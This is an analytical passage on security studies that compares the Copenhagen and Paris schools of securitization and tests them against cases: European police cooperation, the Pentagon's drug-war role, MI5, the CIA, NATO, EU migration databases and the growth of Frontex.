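Bigo's other main influence is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who coined the word *governmentality* for ways of governing that go beyond laws and commands. A government also influences people by counting them, setting norms and arranging their surroundings so that they regulate themselves. A water meter is one example, because a farmer who can see the cost of each hour's pumping may pump less without being ordered to.

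Bigo uses the term *governmentality of unease* for governing people through a vague, continuing worry. Officials describe a society full of risks, offer to manage them, and sort people by how risky they seem. Unease is milder than the fear of violent death that Huysmans associated with securitization. It also has no obvious end, since nobody can announce that all risk is over. People may accept another identity check without believing that their country faces an emergency.

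Bigo calls the kind of surveillance that goes with this the *ban-opticon*. He adapted the term from the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could look into every cell, and because prisoners could not tell when he was watching, they would behave all the time. Foucault used the panopticon as a model of modern discipline. Bigo thought the model had limits, and proposed the ban-opticon to describe surveillance that singles out a minority to exclude. At an airport, for example, officials collect data on all passengers, let most of them through quickly and stop the few whose profile suggests future trouble.

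In *The Ban*, Lebbe (2011) applies the idea to the Schengen area, the group of European countries that removed checks at their shared borders. A rich elite can travel freely, while digital techniques help officials select and exclude unwanted migrants in advance. The people they exclude may have done nothing wrong. Bigo and Delmas-Marty illustrate this in *The State and Surveillance* by quoting a Philip K. Dick story in which the police admit that the future murderers they arrest have broken no law. Bigo compares the reasoning to the future perfect tense, because officials act on what a person *will have done*.

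In a later article in *Foucault Studies*, Bigo writes that suspicion falls on particular categories of people, but that the list of categories "is growing to include everyone". This is hard to reconcile with his concept of the ban-opticon, which starts to resemble the panopticon if the list includes everyone. He could answer that agencies may keep a file on every traveller but detain very few of them, so the exclusion lies in how they use the files.

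### Small routines and policy instruments

Jef Huysmans questioned whether the word "act" suits routine security work, since it implies that somebody decides something and the situation then changes. In a 2011 article he wrote about what he called "little security nothings", such as writing an algorithm, routinely collecting data or watching security camera footage. None of these would count as an event, but together they can cast suspicion on a group of people. In *The Politics of Insecurity*, Huysmans had already argued that security policies develop gradually from what officials did before. He also observed that new technology often comes before the political argument about it and influences what politicians then propose.

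The phrase is useful, but it gives researchers little help in deciding which routines to count, since even a camera in a supermarket car park is a small routine of security. One sensible limit would be to count only routines that change how officials treat somebody, as when a labourer loses a day's work because his name appeared on a list.

Thierry Balzacq, who made the audience central to one version of the theory, also studied security without an audience. He examined policy instruments, the tools governments use to address a problem, such as laws, visas and databases. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, which he co-wrote, these instruments reflect the outlook of the people who work with them and organize how those people deal with one another. A form that asks about a labourer's criminal record but not his injuries encourages clerks to see him as a possible offender. Balzacq found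 that when the European Union connected its databases on internal and external security, some of the staff who used them came to work as security professionals.

Researchers can study a security instrument such as a database without guessing whether an audience was convinced, because its rules specify who may search it and for what purpose. According to Baele and Thomson, practices such as building border fences and creating specialist agencies put security measures into effect without a securitizing move, and can also lead the public to see migration as a threat.

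Law can work in the same way. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones, where officials hold travellers not admitted to the country. Governments often create these zones through ordinary legislation, although they look like clear examples of exceptional measures. *‘Securitization’ revisited* concludes from her work that exceptional measures cannot be the test for securitization. The Copenhagen School would answer that no securitization has occurred in such cases, because nobody declared a threat to survival and officials followed the rules. The disagreement is partly about how to define securitization, but it determines which cases researchers collect.

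### What Bigo found in European police cooperation

Bigo based his argument on European police cooperation in the 1980s and early 1990s. For his 1993 article, he read what politicians, police officers, journalists and terrorism specialists had written about three alleged threats: terrorism, drug mafias and riots in the suburbs. He compared their claims with the results of police investigations and with rival official statistics. He published a longer study, the book *Polices en réseaux*, in 1996.

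His clearest case is "euroterrorism". In 1984 and 1985, several small revolutionary groups, including the Red Army Faction in West Germany and Action directe in France, attacked targets connected with NATO. Specialists described a single European movement that served Moscow's aims, and some expected a general uprising. Ordinary detective work showed instead that the groups were turning to one another because they were isolated at home and could not find recruits. Their links amounted to a few wanted people exchanging addresses of hiding places and occasionally considering a joint attack on American forces.

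Bigo found that the record does not fit the usual history, in which European governments began to cooperate against terrorism because the terrorists had begun to cooperate. An informal group of France, Belgium and West Germany quickly met the real need to exchange information. Trevi, a forum that European interior ministers had set up in the 1970s, was particularly ineffective. It passed on information late, and the information was closer to newspaper reporting than to anything the police could use in an operation. When Trevi later held seminars on euroterrorism, each delegation talked only about its own country's groups.

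Bigo therefore attributed the exaggeration more to bureaucratic routine than to any elaborate plan against liberty. Police services had already started working together unofficially, because governments planned to remove border controls within Europe and this would change police jobs. A European terrorist threat gave them a publicly acceptable reason for the cooperation and the funding it needed. In some countries, officers who had served in specialist units were also promoted faster.

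Drug enforcement gave police an even better reason to cooperate, because hardly anyone defends heroin traffickers and the trade crosses borders. It produced some of the first informal European police structures and the first liaison officers, who work alongside another country's police and pass information between the two forces. Bigo wrote that Europol, the planned European police agency, would first collect intelligence on drugs, which governments had already announced. Europol did begin this way in January 1994, as a drugs unit in The Hague. Bigo also noticed that many experts on terrorism had become experts on the mafia. He did not consider the two dangers equal, because the revolutionaries were few and had no money, while drug organizations were rich.

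The dispute about border controls shows how an agency's position can influence its figures. Services whose jobs depended on the internal borders produced statistics meant to prove that they stopped more than half of all criminal traffic there. Other studies found that the share was below 20% and that many of those successes came from information received beforehand. According to Bigo, the services used such contradictory numbers to compete over their places in the new arrangements.

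This is good evidence that officials and experts exaggerated euroterrorism and that the exaggeration was useful to some of them, but weaker evidence that they exaggerated because it was useful. Bigo called the link a working hypothesis that needed detailed study in each country, and acknowledged that only a much larger body of texts could be fully convincing. The Cold War is a competing explanation, because many people in 1984 were ready to blame Moscow for any bombing, whether or not their budgets depended on it.

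### Exception and routine compared

The Copenhagen and Paris accounts lead to different expectations about the same government.

| | Exception | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Where power should grow | In new powers that break existing rules, soon after someone declares a threat | In budgets, databases and ordinary regulations, a little each year |
| Who is likely to notice | Parliament, the press and the courts, because the securitizing actor has to address them | Other professionals, auditors and the people whom officials stop or refuse |
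| What would stop it | An audience's refusal, a court ruling or the end of the emergency | Smaller budgets, limits on sharing data or different training |

The predictions differ most when an audience refuses to grant officials extraordinary powers. If officials' power depends on declaring an exception, a refusal should stop the work, but if it depends on routine, they should be able to continue much of the work less publicly. Total Information Awareness partly supports both predictions, since Congress stopped the public programme but parts of it survived in intelligence work.

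In a 2014 article, Philippe Bourbeau called these the logic of exception and the logic of routine, and criticized scholars for treating them as rivals. He proposed combining them so that researchers could study both how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter and how that treatment lasts. In the republic, years of counting water-related offences could prepare viewers to believe the prime minister's broadcast. Parliament's vote could then create new routines, such as a military register of wells that clerks keep updating long after the soldiers have left.

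The combined account describes most real cases better than either half alone, but it is harder to disprove. A researcher could attribute any sudden growth in power to the exception and any slow growth to routine, and no case would count against the account. To avoid this, she would have to predict a sequence before examining the cases. She might predict, for example, that agencies with linked files will receive emergency powers more easily than agencies without them, and then look for cases where they did not.

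### Interest, expertise and threats that agencies play down

Explanations based on professional interest are easy to protect from contrary evidence, because an agency's loud warnings can be read as a bid for money and its silence as an effort to guard its reputation. Bigo's account can be tested only where he makes claims that evidence could contradict. He says that police cooperation was already under way when the alarm about euroterrorism began, and archives could show that it was not. His account also implies that agencies with a stake in a threat will rate it higher than agencies without one. The border statistics fit that prediction, but they do not show the true share of criminal traffic stopped at the frontier. Bigo allowed that the low estimates could also serve interests, including those of people who wanted to modernize the police.

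Separating interest from honest expertise is even harder. A customs officer who has spent twenty years finding heroin in lorries knows things that a sociologist does not, but he would also lose his job if the border opened. Habitus explains how he can sincerely overestimate what his work achieves, but it doesn't help decide whether he is right. That requires checking his claims against evidence he did not produce.

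Bigo's own material suggests that security professionals do some of this checking themselves. Police investigators discovered how weak the links between the revolutionary groups were. Senior officials from ministries of justice, the interior and sometimes defence also met to discuss supposed combinations such as "narco-terrorism", and Bigo credits them with a sense of nuance and with doubting that one problem automatically led to another. The field therefore does not simply inflate every threat, although the term "euroterrorism" remained in use after the investigations had undermined it. An agency's response to evidence against one of its warnings probably reveals more about its motives than the warning itself does.

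Agencies also play threats down. For years J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, denied that a national mafia existed, while the smaller Federal Bureau of Narcotics insisted that it did. He changed course after police in New York State discovered a large meeting of mafia bosses in November 1957. His earlier denial is at odds with the theory that every agency exaggerates the threats within its reach. Competition within the field may explain the denial, since accepting the claim meant conceding that a rival was right, but anyone could supply that explanation afterwards.

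Between 2000 and 2006 a German neo-Nazi group, the National Socialist Underground, murdered nine men, eight of Turkish or Kurdish background and one Greek. The police looked mainly for drug dealers, gangs and family feuds among immigrants, and Bavarian investigators named their special team Bosporus. The group's role became known only in November 2011. Security services that simply wanted larger budgets could have used a neo-Nazi murder campaign as an excellent argument, but they missed it. Officers who had learned to associate immigrants with crime, however, could easily see the victims as suspects. The case counts against the part of Bigo's account that relies on budgets and supports the part about trained habits.

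## How security agencies took on new missions after the Cold War

In 1995 Wæver remarked that Western security establishments had distrusted talk of non-military security during the 1980s, because it implied that armies received too large a share of the money. After 1989, once the Soviet threat had faded, he wrote, they began to embrace it as a means of "maintaining their own societal relevance", and it also gave security analysts something to work on. His example was *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which in late 1989 published a special issue with articles on the economy, the environment, migration and drugs.

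The agencies' laws, budgets and staff numbers are a better test of Wæver's remark than a journal, which shows what analysts wrote rather than what agencies did. If agencies grow and shrink with the threats they face, those that had prepared for war with the Soviet Union should have shrunk when it collapsed in 1991, whereas agencies intent on their own survival should have found new threats to replace it. Mandate extension means adding threats or tasks to those an agency was created to handle. It can happen because the agency wants to keep its staff, because politicians insist, or because a danger has grown, so it matters who proposed each new task and when.

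### The Pentagon and the drug war

President Ronald Reagan declared drug trafficking a threat to national security in April 1986, and some members of Congress wanted the armed forces to do more about it. The military was already lending equipment and flying surveillance missions for the police and customs. *Drug Control* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, put the cost of this help at about $389 million in the 1987 financial year, when the Pentagon spent $274 billion. The auditors interviewed officials from the military and law enforcement agencies and found that neither wanted a much larger military role. Both would have preferred Congress to give the money directly to law enforcement.

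In June 1988 the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told Congress that equipment designed for war was of doubtful value in police work, and that diverting it would leave his forces less ready to fight. According to Schnaubelt (1994), in *Can the Military's Effectiveness in the Drug War Be Measured?*, military leaders also thought the drug war unwinnable and worried about breaking with the American tradition of keeping soldiers out of law enforcement. He writes that one might say the Pentagon entered the drug war "kicking and screaming". Some politicians had little patience with this reluctance, and Congressman Larry Hopkins said the services would have to "lace up their combat boots and get involved".

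The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1989* (1988) became law on 29 September 1988. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (1991), it made the Pentagon the lead agency for detecting and monitoring drugs arriving by air or sea. The Pentagon also had to link the communications of the agencies involved and fund state governors' plans for using the National Guard, but soldiers still could not make arrests.

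Congress gave the Pentagon this task in response to crack cocaine and frightened voters. The Pentagon did not acquire it by looking for a substitute for the Soviet threat, because the Berlin Wall opened more than thirteen months later. *Dead-End Drug Wars* (Andreas, Bertram and colleagues, 1991) reports that by the end of the decade more Americans named drugs as the greatest threat to the country than any other problem.

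The military's attitude then seemed to change quickly. Five weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, the Los Angeles Times article *In Reversal, Military Seeks Drug War Role* (1989) reported that the armed forces had begun to see the drug war as "a lucrative haven" while their traditional mission shrank. The ten top field commanders had proposed new anti-drug work, from launching satellites to intercepting heroin at sea.

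This is close to what the self-interest explanation predicts, but the commanders may also have been obeying orders. In September 1989 President George Bush had devoted his first national television address to drugs, and the new defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had declared fighting them a high-priority mission. A study published by the Transnational Institute, an Amsterdam research group, found that many regional commanders drew up their plans reluctantly, because the Pentagon had told them to. The exception was Southern Command, based in Panama and responsible for Latin America, which drew up its plans eagerly.

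Congress appropriated $300 million for the Pentagon's anti-drug work in the 1989 financial year, $450 million in 1990 and about $1.1 billion in 1991. Some legislators suspected that the armed services were using the programme to pay for other things. In September 1991 a Senate committee warned that it would not let the programme fund projects that the ordinary defence budget could not cover.

GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) found that nobody had set measurable goals for the military's surveillance of smugglers. The annual cost of flying hours and ship time for this work had risen from about $120 million to $293 million since 1990, the year the Pentagon reported that it had fully expanded its role. The estimated flow of cocaine into the United States had not fallen appreciably.

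The Pentagon's argument about readiness had also reversed. In 1988 Carlucci had warned that drug patrols would make his forces less ready for war. When the auditors suggested in 1993 that Congress cut at least $72 million from the patrols, defence officials replied that all their flying hours and ship time, including time spent on smugglers, were essential training for war. They also conceded that some of the patrols did not provide such training. Experience could have changed their minds, but it looks as though, within five years of resisting the task, the Pentagon wanted to keep the money that came with it.

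The Pentagon's attachment to drug work had limits. The Los Angeles Times, in *Pentagon Is Scaling Back Its Drug-Fighting Activities* (1994), attributed a retreat to military budget cuts and President Bill Clinton's greater emphasis on discouraging drug use at home. Later, the Pentagon told Congress that supporting troops in combat abroad mattered more than detecting drug traffic, according to Truthdig's *Foreign Adventures Force Drug War Cuts*. It planned to withdraw as many as ten Black Hawk helicopters from anti-drug work in the Caribbean. Its legal duty to detect drug traffic was still in the U.S. Code in July 2025, under *Detection and monitoring of aerial and maritime transit of illegal drugs*.

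Andreas and Price (2001), in *From War Fighting to Crime Fighting*, see the drug war as part of a wider shift in which rich states worry less about military invasion and more about people who evade their laws. They argue that in the United States, officials described crime as a security problem, police forces acquired military technology, intelligence officers worked more closely with detectives, and soldiers took part in policing at home and abroad. They call the result "a militarization of policing and a domestication of soldiering".

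The American military clearly took on more drug work after the Cold War, but the size of the shift is easy to exaggerate. In the 1993 financial year, all drug work took less than 1% of the defence budget, and most American soldiers were still training for war.

### MI5 and serious crime

Britain's MI5 spent much of the Cold War watching Soviet spies and British communists. By 1993, when it published its first booklet about itself, it was devoting about 70% of its effort to terrorism. It had taken on some of this only in 1992, when the government gave it the lead in intelligence work against Irish republican terrorism in Great Britain. The Metropolitan Police Special Branch had held that role since the 1880s and did not want to lose it. When the Irish Republican Army (IRA) announced a ceasefire in August 1994, MI5 seemed likely to lose the main mission that had replaced its work against the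 Soviet Union.

Over the next year British newspapers reported that MI5 was seeking a role against organized crime and that senior police officers were uneasy about it. In October 1995 Prime Minister John Major told the Conservative Party conference that he would change the law to let MI5 help. In July 1996 Parliament passed the Security Service Act, which allowed MI5 to support the police in preventing and detecting serious crime. The act also let ministers authorize MI5 to enter property in such cases. Its definition of serious crime covered offences by a large number of people "in pursuit of a common purpose", and civil liberties groups feared this might include protesters.

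The order of events fits self-interest better here than in the American case, because MI5's existing work appeared to be shrinking before the new task came up. But newspaper reports of lobbying often come from rivals, and the police had an obvious reason to present MI5 as an intruder. Organized crime was also a real problem, and MI5 could plausibly help with it because it knew how to follow people and recruit informers. The IRA ended its ceasefire by bombing London's Docklands in February 1996, when the bill was already before Parliament. Ministers went ahead with the bill even though MI5 no longer lacked work.

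MI5 suspended its work on serious crime in 2006, when the government opened the Serious Organised Crime Agency. After the London bombings of the previous summer, MI5 wanted its staff for counter-terrorism. The agency was therefore willing to drop a task, but it gave up little by doing so, because its budget was growing quickly and it kept its 1996 legal power to resume the work.

### The CIA and economic intelligence

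After the Cold War, some American politicians and former officials wanted the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to help the country compete with Japan and Western Europe. Stansfield Turner, who had run the CIA in the late 1970s, argued in 1991 that if economic strength was now part of national security, the United States should be willing to steal economic secrets. Economic intelligence usually meant work such as studying a foreign government's finances or its position in trade talks. Turner was proposing that spies also collect secrets that would benefit American business.

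The CIA was willing to gather economic intelligence for the government but not to spy for companies. Its director, Robert Gates, said in April 1992 that nearly 40% of new intelligence requests from government departments were economic. He ruled out spying for companies, quoting one of his officers who was prepared to die for his country but not for a firm. It would also have been difficult in practice, because the agency would have had to choose which American company received a stolen secret and decide whether a firm with foreign owners and factories abroad counted as American.

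His successor, James Woolsey, told the Senate in February 1993 that economic intelligence was the hottest topic in intelligence policy. He also said that the country had slain a large dragon but now lived in a jungle full of poisonous snakes. Some of the new threats were real, even if a sceptic could read the remark as a request for money. Later that month, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. The more modest economic work also carried risks. In 1995 France accused several Americans of spying on its trade policy and asked them to leave.

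The CIA did extend its mandate in other areas, usually with encouragement from politicians. The journalist Michael Massing described a new Counter Narcotics Center at the agency's headquarters, where some 100 agents traced drug cartels' operations. In 1990 Al Gore, then a senator, asked whether spy satellite images could help scientists study the environment, and the agency later gave a group of scientists access to secret archives. This environmental work fits the sequence Wæver described, but it began with a politician who cared about the climate, and it cost very little.

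The CIA's new missions did not protect it from cuts. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced bills to abolish it. George Tenet, who became director in 1997, told Congress in 2002 that American intelligence agencies had lost nearly a quarter of their positions during the 1990s. He was defending their record after the attacks of September 2001 and had good reason to stress their lack of resources. But the official commission on the attacks also found that only 25 trainees became officers in the CIA's clandestine service in 1995.

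### NATO beyond collective defence

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) had a more serious problem than any national agency, because its members had founded it in 1949 to defend one another and nobody now seemed likely to attack them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz predicted in 1993 that it would not last many more years. NATO had already begun to revise its purpose. Its strategic concept of November 1991, which sets out the alliance's purpose, described the remaining risks as "multi-faceted in nature and multi-directional" and mentioned the spread of weapons of mass destruction, interruptions to the supply of vital resources, terrorism and sabotage.

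The war in Bosnia influenced NATO's later missions more than any search for a new purpose did. From 1993 NATO aircraft enforced a no-fly zone there with the authority of the UN Security Council. In February 1994 they shot down four Bosnian Serb planes, the first combat in the alliance's history. After the peace agreement of 1995, NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia. In 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorization. During that campaign, the members approved a new strategic concept that added crisis response beyond their own territory to the alliance's tasks and listed organized crime and uncontrolled movements of people among its concerns.

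Senator Richard Lugar summed up one argument for new missions in 1993, when he said that NATO must go "out of area or out of business". NATO's own secretary-general, Manfred Wörner, also wanted the alliance to act in Bosnia. The American generals who would have to do much of the fighting were less keen. In October 1992 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in the *New York Times* against limited military action in Bosnia, even though his budget was falling and a new war might have helped him defend it.

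Robert McCalla compared three explanations for NATO's survival in *NATO's Persistence after the Cold War* (1996). Neorealism, a school of international relations, holds that states form alliances against threats, so NATO should have weakened when the Soviet threat disappeared. Organizational theories predict that an organization's staff will resist its closure and look for new tasks. According to institutional theories, members have already built shared headquarters, procedures and habits of consultation, and adapting these takes less money and effort than starting again. McCalla thought that neorealism alone could not explain NATO's persistence and that the other two approaches explained what it left out.

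Like NATO, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's own alliance, had headquarters and staff officers with careers to protect, but it dissolved in July 1991 because its members wanted to leave. NATO's members wanted to stay, and former Pact members were soon asking to join. An alliance's staff may look for new tasks, but they need governments that want the alliance to continue. Many Eastern European governments wanted NATO for its original purpose because they did not believe the danger from Russia had gone for good.

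### Smaller budgets and longer lists of threats

The approximate figures below show how far some resources fell after the Cold War.

| | Around the end of the Cold War | Later |
|---|---|---|
| American active-duty military personnel | 2.1 million (1989) | 1.4 million (1999) |
| American defence spending as a share of the economy | 5.5% (1989) | 3% (1999) |
| American troops in Europe | More than 300,000 (1989) | 100,000 (1999) |
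| MI5 staff | 2,000 (1993) | Slightly under 2,000 (2001) |

American defence spending fell by more than a quarter, after inflation, between 1989 and 1998. The Pentagon's drug budget grew early in that period, but even its peak of $1.22 billion, in the 1992 financial year, could not make up for the loss of tens of billions a year elsewhere. The cuts in intelligence followed a steep rise in spending in the 1980s, but they were still large enough to reduce recruitment.

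After the Cold War, the armed forces and the CIA shrank, much as expected if agencies respond to threats, but they also took on new tasks, as expected if agencies protect their own interests. The cuts are strong evidence against the claim that security agencies can persuade legislators to approve whatever budget they want. The agencies may still have shrunk less than they would have without the new tasks. The budget figures also don't show how much money the agencies requested, only what legislators approved.

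### Telling self-interest from adaptation

An agency can want a task for selfish reasons and still be right that somebody needs to do it. Why the agency took on the task and whether the threat is real are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one cannot settle the other.

Motives are easiest to establish from papers that an agency wrote before it received the task. The field commanders' proposals of December 1989 would be strong evidence of self-interest if the commanders sent them unprompted, but much weaker evidence if Cheney ordered every command to produce some. For MI5, a researcher would want to know whether the idea of working on crime first appeared in its own files, the Home Office's or the prime minister's office's.

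Whether an agency will spend its own money on a task also indicates how much it values the task. Law enforcement officials GAO interviewed in 1988 said they would not ask for some of the military's help if they had to pay for it, which suggests that they valued it at less than it cost. An agency that moves money from its old work to a new task shows more conviction than one that accepts the task only with new money. By this standard, the Pentagon's later preference for combat missions suggests that it never considered drugs as important as its commanders' plans had implied.

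A researcher can also compare an agency's new mission with the danger it is meant to address. In 1988 customs officials believed that much of the drug supply arrived in shipping containers, and they could inspect no more than 3% of them. They wanted more inspectors, but the military provided radar, ships and aircraft, which were good at finding small planes and boats. The military appears to have fitted the threat to its equipment, but the law also prevented soldiers from searching cargo, and Congress had specifically ordered the Pentagon to watch the air and sea.

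Refusals of new missions are good evidence against the idea that agencies always want to grow, especially when the agency's budget is shrinking, as it was when Gates refused to spy for companies and Powell was reluctant to intervene in Bosnia. They are weaker evidence of public spirit, since an agency can also refuse work out of self-interest. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies often care more about autonomy than size, and avoid tasks that could divide their staff, embarrass them or put them under someone else's control. The Pentagon's resistance to drug work in 1988 fits his argument well, since that work meant serving the police and taking the blame for cocaine that still got through.

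Comparing parts of the same organization helps separate these motives, because they face the same politicians and news. Southern Command had few major war plans to protect and welcomed the drug war, while commands with larger military responsibilities were mostly reluctant. If the danger alone had decided their response, the commands along the drug routes should have been the willing ones. But Southern Command was also closest to the cocaine, so its eagerness fits both explanations. A better comparison would be a command on a major drug route that also had a demanding war to prepare for.

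## Migration in Europe and the growth of Frontex

European Union governments founded Frontex, the EU's border agency, in 2004 to help their border guards work together. It had no Cold War mission to replace. At the end of its first year in Warsaw, it had fewer than 50 staff. It now has armed officers in its own uniform, and in October 2026 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked for a force of 30,000. European officials had been linking migration with security for nearly twenty years by the time Frontex opened.

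### The Schengen bargain

In June 1985 France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed, in the Luxembourg village of Schengen, to remove the checks at the borders between them. Anyone who entered one of these countries could then travel to the others without showing a passport, so each government would depend on its neighbours' border guards. A 1990 convention therefore tied open internal borders to common rules for the external border, shared visa rules, police cooperation and a joint database of people to refuse entry. The first members ended their checks in March 1995, and the arrangements became part of EU law in 1999.

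Officials called the new controls compensatory measures, which implied that open borders would make people less safe. Jef Huysmans questioned this reasoning in a 2000 article on the EU and the securitization of migration. He argued that the single market, an economic project, had become an internal security project because officials assumed that border checks had been a main protection against crime and illegal immigration. Once governments accepted this assumption, the same groups of interior ministry officials dealt with migration, terrorism and drugs, and migration came to look like the same sort of problem as the other two.

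Huysmans also described how politicians presented migrants as a threat to the national culture, or as taking jobs and benefits from citizens when welfare states were short of money. Neither claim requires anyone to declare an immediate threat to the nation's survival, and in his account migration became a security matter gradually.

The political scientist Virginie Guiraudon described interior ministries' move to European cooperation as "venue-shopping", because officials meeting in Brussels could agree on controls without the parliaments and judges who restrained them at home. This explains the 1990s better than later years, because from 2005 the European Parliament had an equal say over most laws on borders and irregular migration.

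### Terrorism and migration after September 2001

In *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*, Boswell (2007) found little evidence in newspapers, parliamentary debates and EU statements that European politicians had used the attacks of September 2001 to securitize migration. Many scholars thought the attacks had given them an opportunity to do so. The British home secretary, David Blunkett, and his German counterpart, Otto Schily, did connect terrorism with asylum-seekers in the first weeks, but from late 2001 onwards terrorism almost disappeared from debates about irregular migration.

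Spain is her most striking case. Most of the suspects held by police after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 were Moroccan, and Morocco was also the main country of origin of irregular migrants. This gave the government an unusually good opportunity to securitize migration. Instead, the new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, shifted the emphasis of migration policy from security to the needs of the labour market. Between February and April 2005, his government legalized more than 700,000 irregular migrants, of whom Moroccans were the largest group.

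Boswell thinks the attempt to link migration to terrorism failed partly because the link was implausible. The public pictured terrorists as trained and well-funded fanatics, which did not match the usual images of desperate people in boats or of immigrants cheating the welfare system. Many suspects also turned out to be Europeans. A committee reviewing Britain's law on detaining foreign suspects reported in 2003 that nearly half the people of interest to the authorities were British. It added that deporting a terrorist might only move the danger to another country. European governments were also trying to attract skilled workers, students and tourists, so they had reason not to frighten voters about foreigners.

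Boswell's evidence covers only the link between terrorism and irregular migration, over about four years. Governments could securitize migration in other ways, and she mentions that Italy declared a state of emergency in March 2002 after a ship carrying 928 Iraqi Kurds landed in Sicily. The link with terrorism also returned after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when opponents of immigration emphasized that two of the attackers had entered through the Greek islands among refugees. Her explanation can account for this, because the facts about the attackers no longer contradicted the claimed link.

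### Databases with a second purpose

Boswell found that security agencies began to use the tools of migration control against terrorism, whereas critical scholars had expected governments to use terrorism to justify migration control.

The Schengen Information System, which opened in 1995, lists wanted people, stolen goods and foreigners whom border guards should turn away. In 2003 it held more than a million records on people, most of them foreigners to be refused entry. Some of these foreigners were criminals or suspects, but many had only broken immigration rules. Police had used the system from the start, and nine days after the September 2001 attacks, EU ministers were considering whether to let other services search it for counter-terrorism.

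The Visa Information System stores the applications, photographs and fingerprints of people who want short-stay visas. A draft law of January 2005 would have let only visa, asylum and immigration authorities search it. In March ministers decided that counter-terrorism services should have access too, and after the London bombings in July they pressed the Commission for a proposal. The Commission then described the lack of police access to several databases as "a serious gap". Governments adopted rules on police access in 2008, three years before the system began operating.

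Eurodac raises the issue of fairness most sharply. It opened in 2003 to store the fingerprints of asylum-seekers and of people caught crossing the border illegally, so that governments could work out which country should consider an asylum claim. Since July 2015 police have been able to search it in cases of terrorism and other serious crime, after trying other databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected that nobody had demonstrated the need. Police can compare a fingerprint from a murder scene with those of every asylum-seeker on file, but they have no prints for most citizens who have never been arrested. Supporters answer that police should not have to ignore evidence a government already holds, and that a match can also identify a victim. New rules that took effect in June 2026 added facial images and lowered the minimum age from fourteen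 to six.

Each of these changes went through ordinary lawmaking, often over several years, which fits the Paris School's account of routine better than the Copenhagen School's account of exception. But Boswell thinks Bigo's continuum of threat hides an important difference between agencies. Intelligence services nearly always want more information. Immigration departments have to satisfy employers, courts and voters at once, and may avoid a new tool if it would expose how many deportations they fail to carry out. This is a good point about organizations, but it matters less to an asylum-seeker whose fingerprints the police are searching, because the search affects him the same way whatever the immigration department wanted.

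Newer systems had a second purpose from the start. The Brussels Times' *EU executive launches first 5-year strategy on migration* lists two of them among the Commission's plans: the Entry/Exit System, which records the border crossings of non-EU travellers, and ETIAS, which screens visitors who need no visa. The laws that created both systems also allowed police to search them.

### What each regulation added

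Governments disagreed about how to share responsibility for the external border. Léonard (2009), in *The creation of FRONTEX and the politics of institutionalisation*, describes the rival models and political struggles behind Frontex. One option was a European corps of border guards, which some governments regarded as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The governments settled on an agency that would coordinate national guards and employ none of its own. Later regulations gradually added powers but left important decisions with the member states.

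| Regulation | What Frontex gained | What remained with governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Coordinating joint operations, training guards, analysing risks and helping with return flights | All the border guards and nearly all the equipment |
| 2007 | Rapid intervention teams, to which governments had to contribute guards | The decision to ask for a team |
| 2011 | Buying or leasing its own equipment, and handling some personal data on suspected criminals; also a fundamental rights officer | Responsibility for controlling the border |
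| 2016 | A reserve of at least 1,500 officers, yearly assessments of national border controls and a larger part in returns | Decisions about whom to return |
| 2019 | A standing corps of 10,000 by 2027, including the agency's own armed officers | Command over operations on their territory |

Under the current law, the other governments can also require a member with seriously deficient border controls to accept specific measures, including help from Frontex. *Frontex takes command* (2026) describes this as a right to intervene, possibly by sending officers without the host's consent. In practice, Frontex would still need the host's cooperation. If the host refused, the others could restore checks at their borders with it, which would hurt its economy and travellers.

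The Commission made a practical argument for the 2019 law. Frontex had depended on member states to volunteer people and equipment, and this had left "persistent gaps" in joint operations, according to the Commission's case as reproduced by EUbusiness. A government facing many arrivals at its own border had little reason to lend its best ship to another. This is a respectable argument for a permanent corps, though it does not establish how large it should be.

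### Testing three explanations of the growth

The next table compares Frontex's resources with its own counts of irregular crossings. The figures are rounded, except for some staff and corps numbers. *Schnelle Eingreiftruppe für Frontex* (2025), in the German civil liberties journal CILIP, gives the size of the corps in March 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU border control* gives the latest staff figure, and the planned corps sizes come from the 2019 regulation. Frontex counts detected crossings rather than people. It counted many people who came in 2015 twice, because they entered the EU in Greece, left it for the western Balkans and entered it again in Hungary or Croatia.

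| Year | Budget (million euros) | Staff | Standing corps | Recorded irregular crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6 | Under 50 | None | No comparable figure |
| 2009 | 88 | About 220 | None | 105,000 |
| 2014 | 93 | 311 | None | 283,000 |
| 2015 | 143 | 309 | None | 1.82 million |
| 2016 | 233 | 365 | None | 511,000 |
| 2019 | 330 | About 750 | None | 142,000 |
| 2023 | 845 | Over 2,000 | 7,500 planned | 380,000 |
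| 2025 | Over 1,000 | Almost 3,000 (2026) | 6,757 in March; 8,000 planned | 178,000 |

The crisis of 2015 comes close to the Copenhagen School's model. More than a million people reached Europe by sea that year, and Germany and several other countries brought back border checks. In November Donald Tusk, who chaired the meetings of EU leaders, said saving Schengen was "a race against time". His claim included a referent object (the passport-free Schengen area), a deadline, and a way out, which was to regain control of the external border. The Commission proposed a stronger Frontex in December, and the new law took effect the following October, which is very fast for the EU. The agency's budget rose by more than half in 2016.

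The Frontex law passed through the ordinary procedure. Two other measures departed furthest from normal practice. In September 2015 interior ministers used an emergency clause in the treaties to move asylum-seekers out of Italy and Greece, outvoting four governments that objected. In March 2016 EU leaders announced an agreement with Turkey to take back people who reached the Greek islands. They did not ask the European Parliament to approve it. The 2015 measure was partly meant to help refugees, so emergency powers do not always work against the people whose arrival prompted them.

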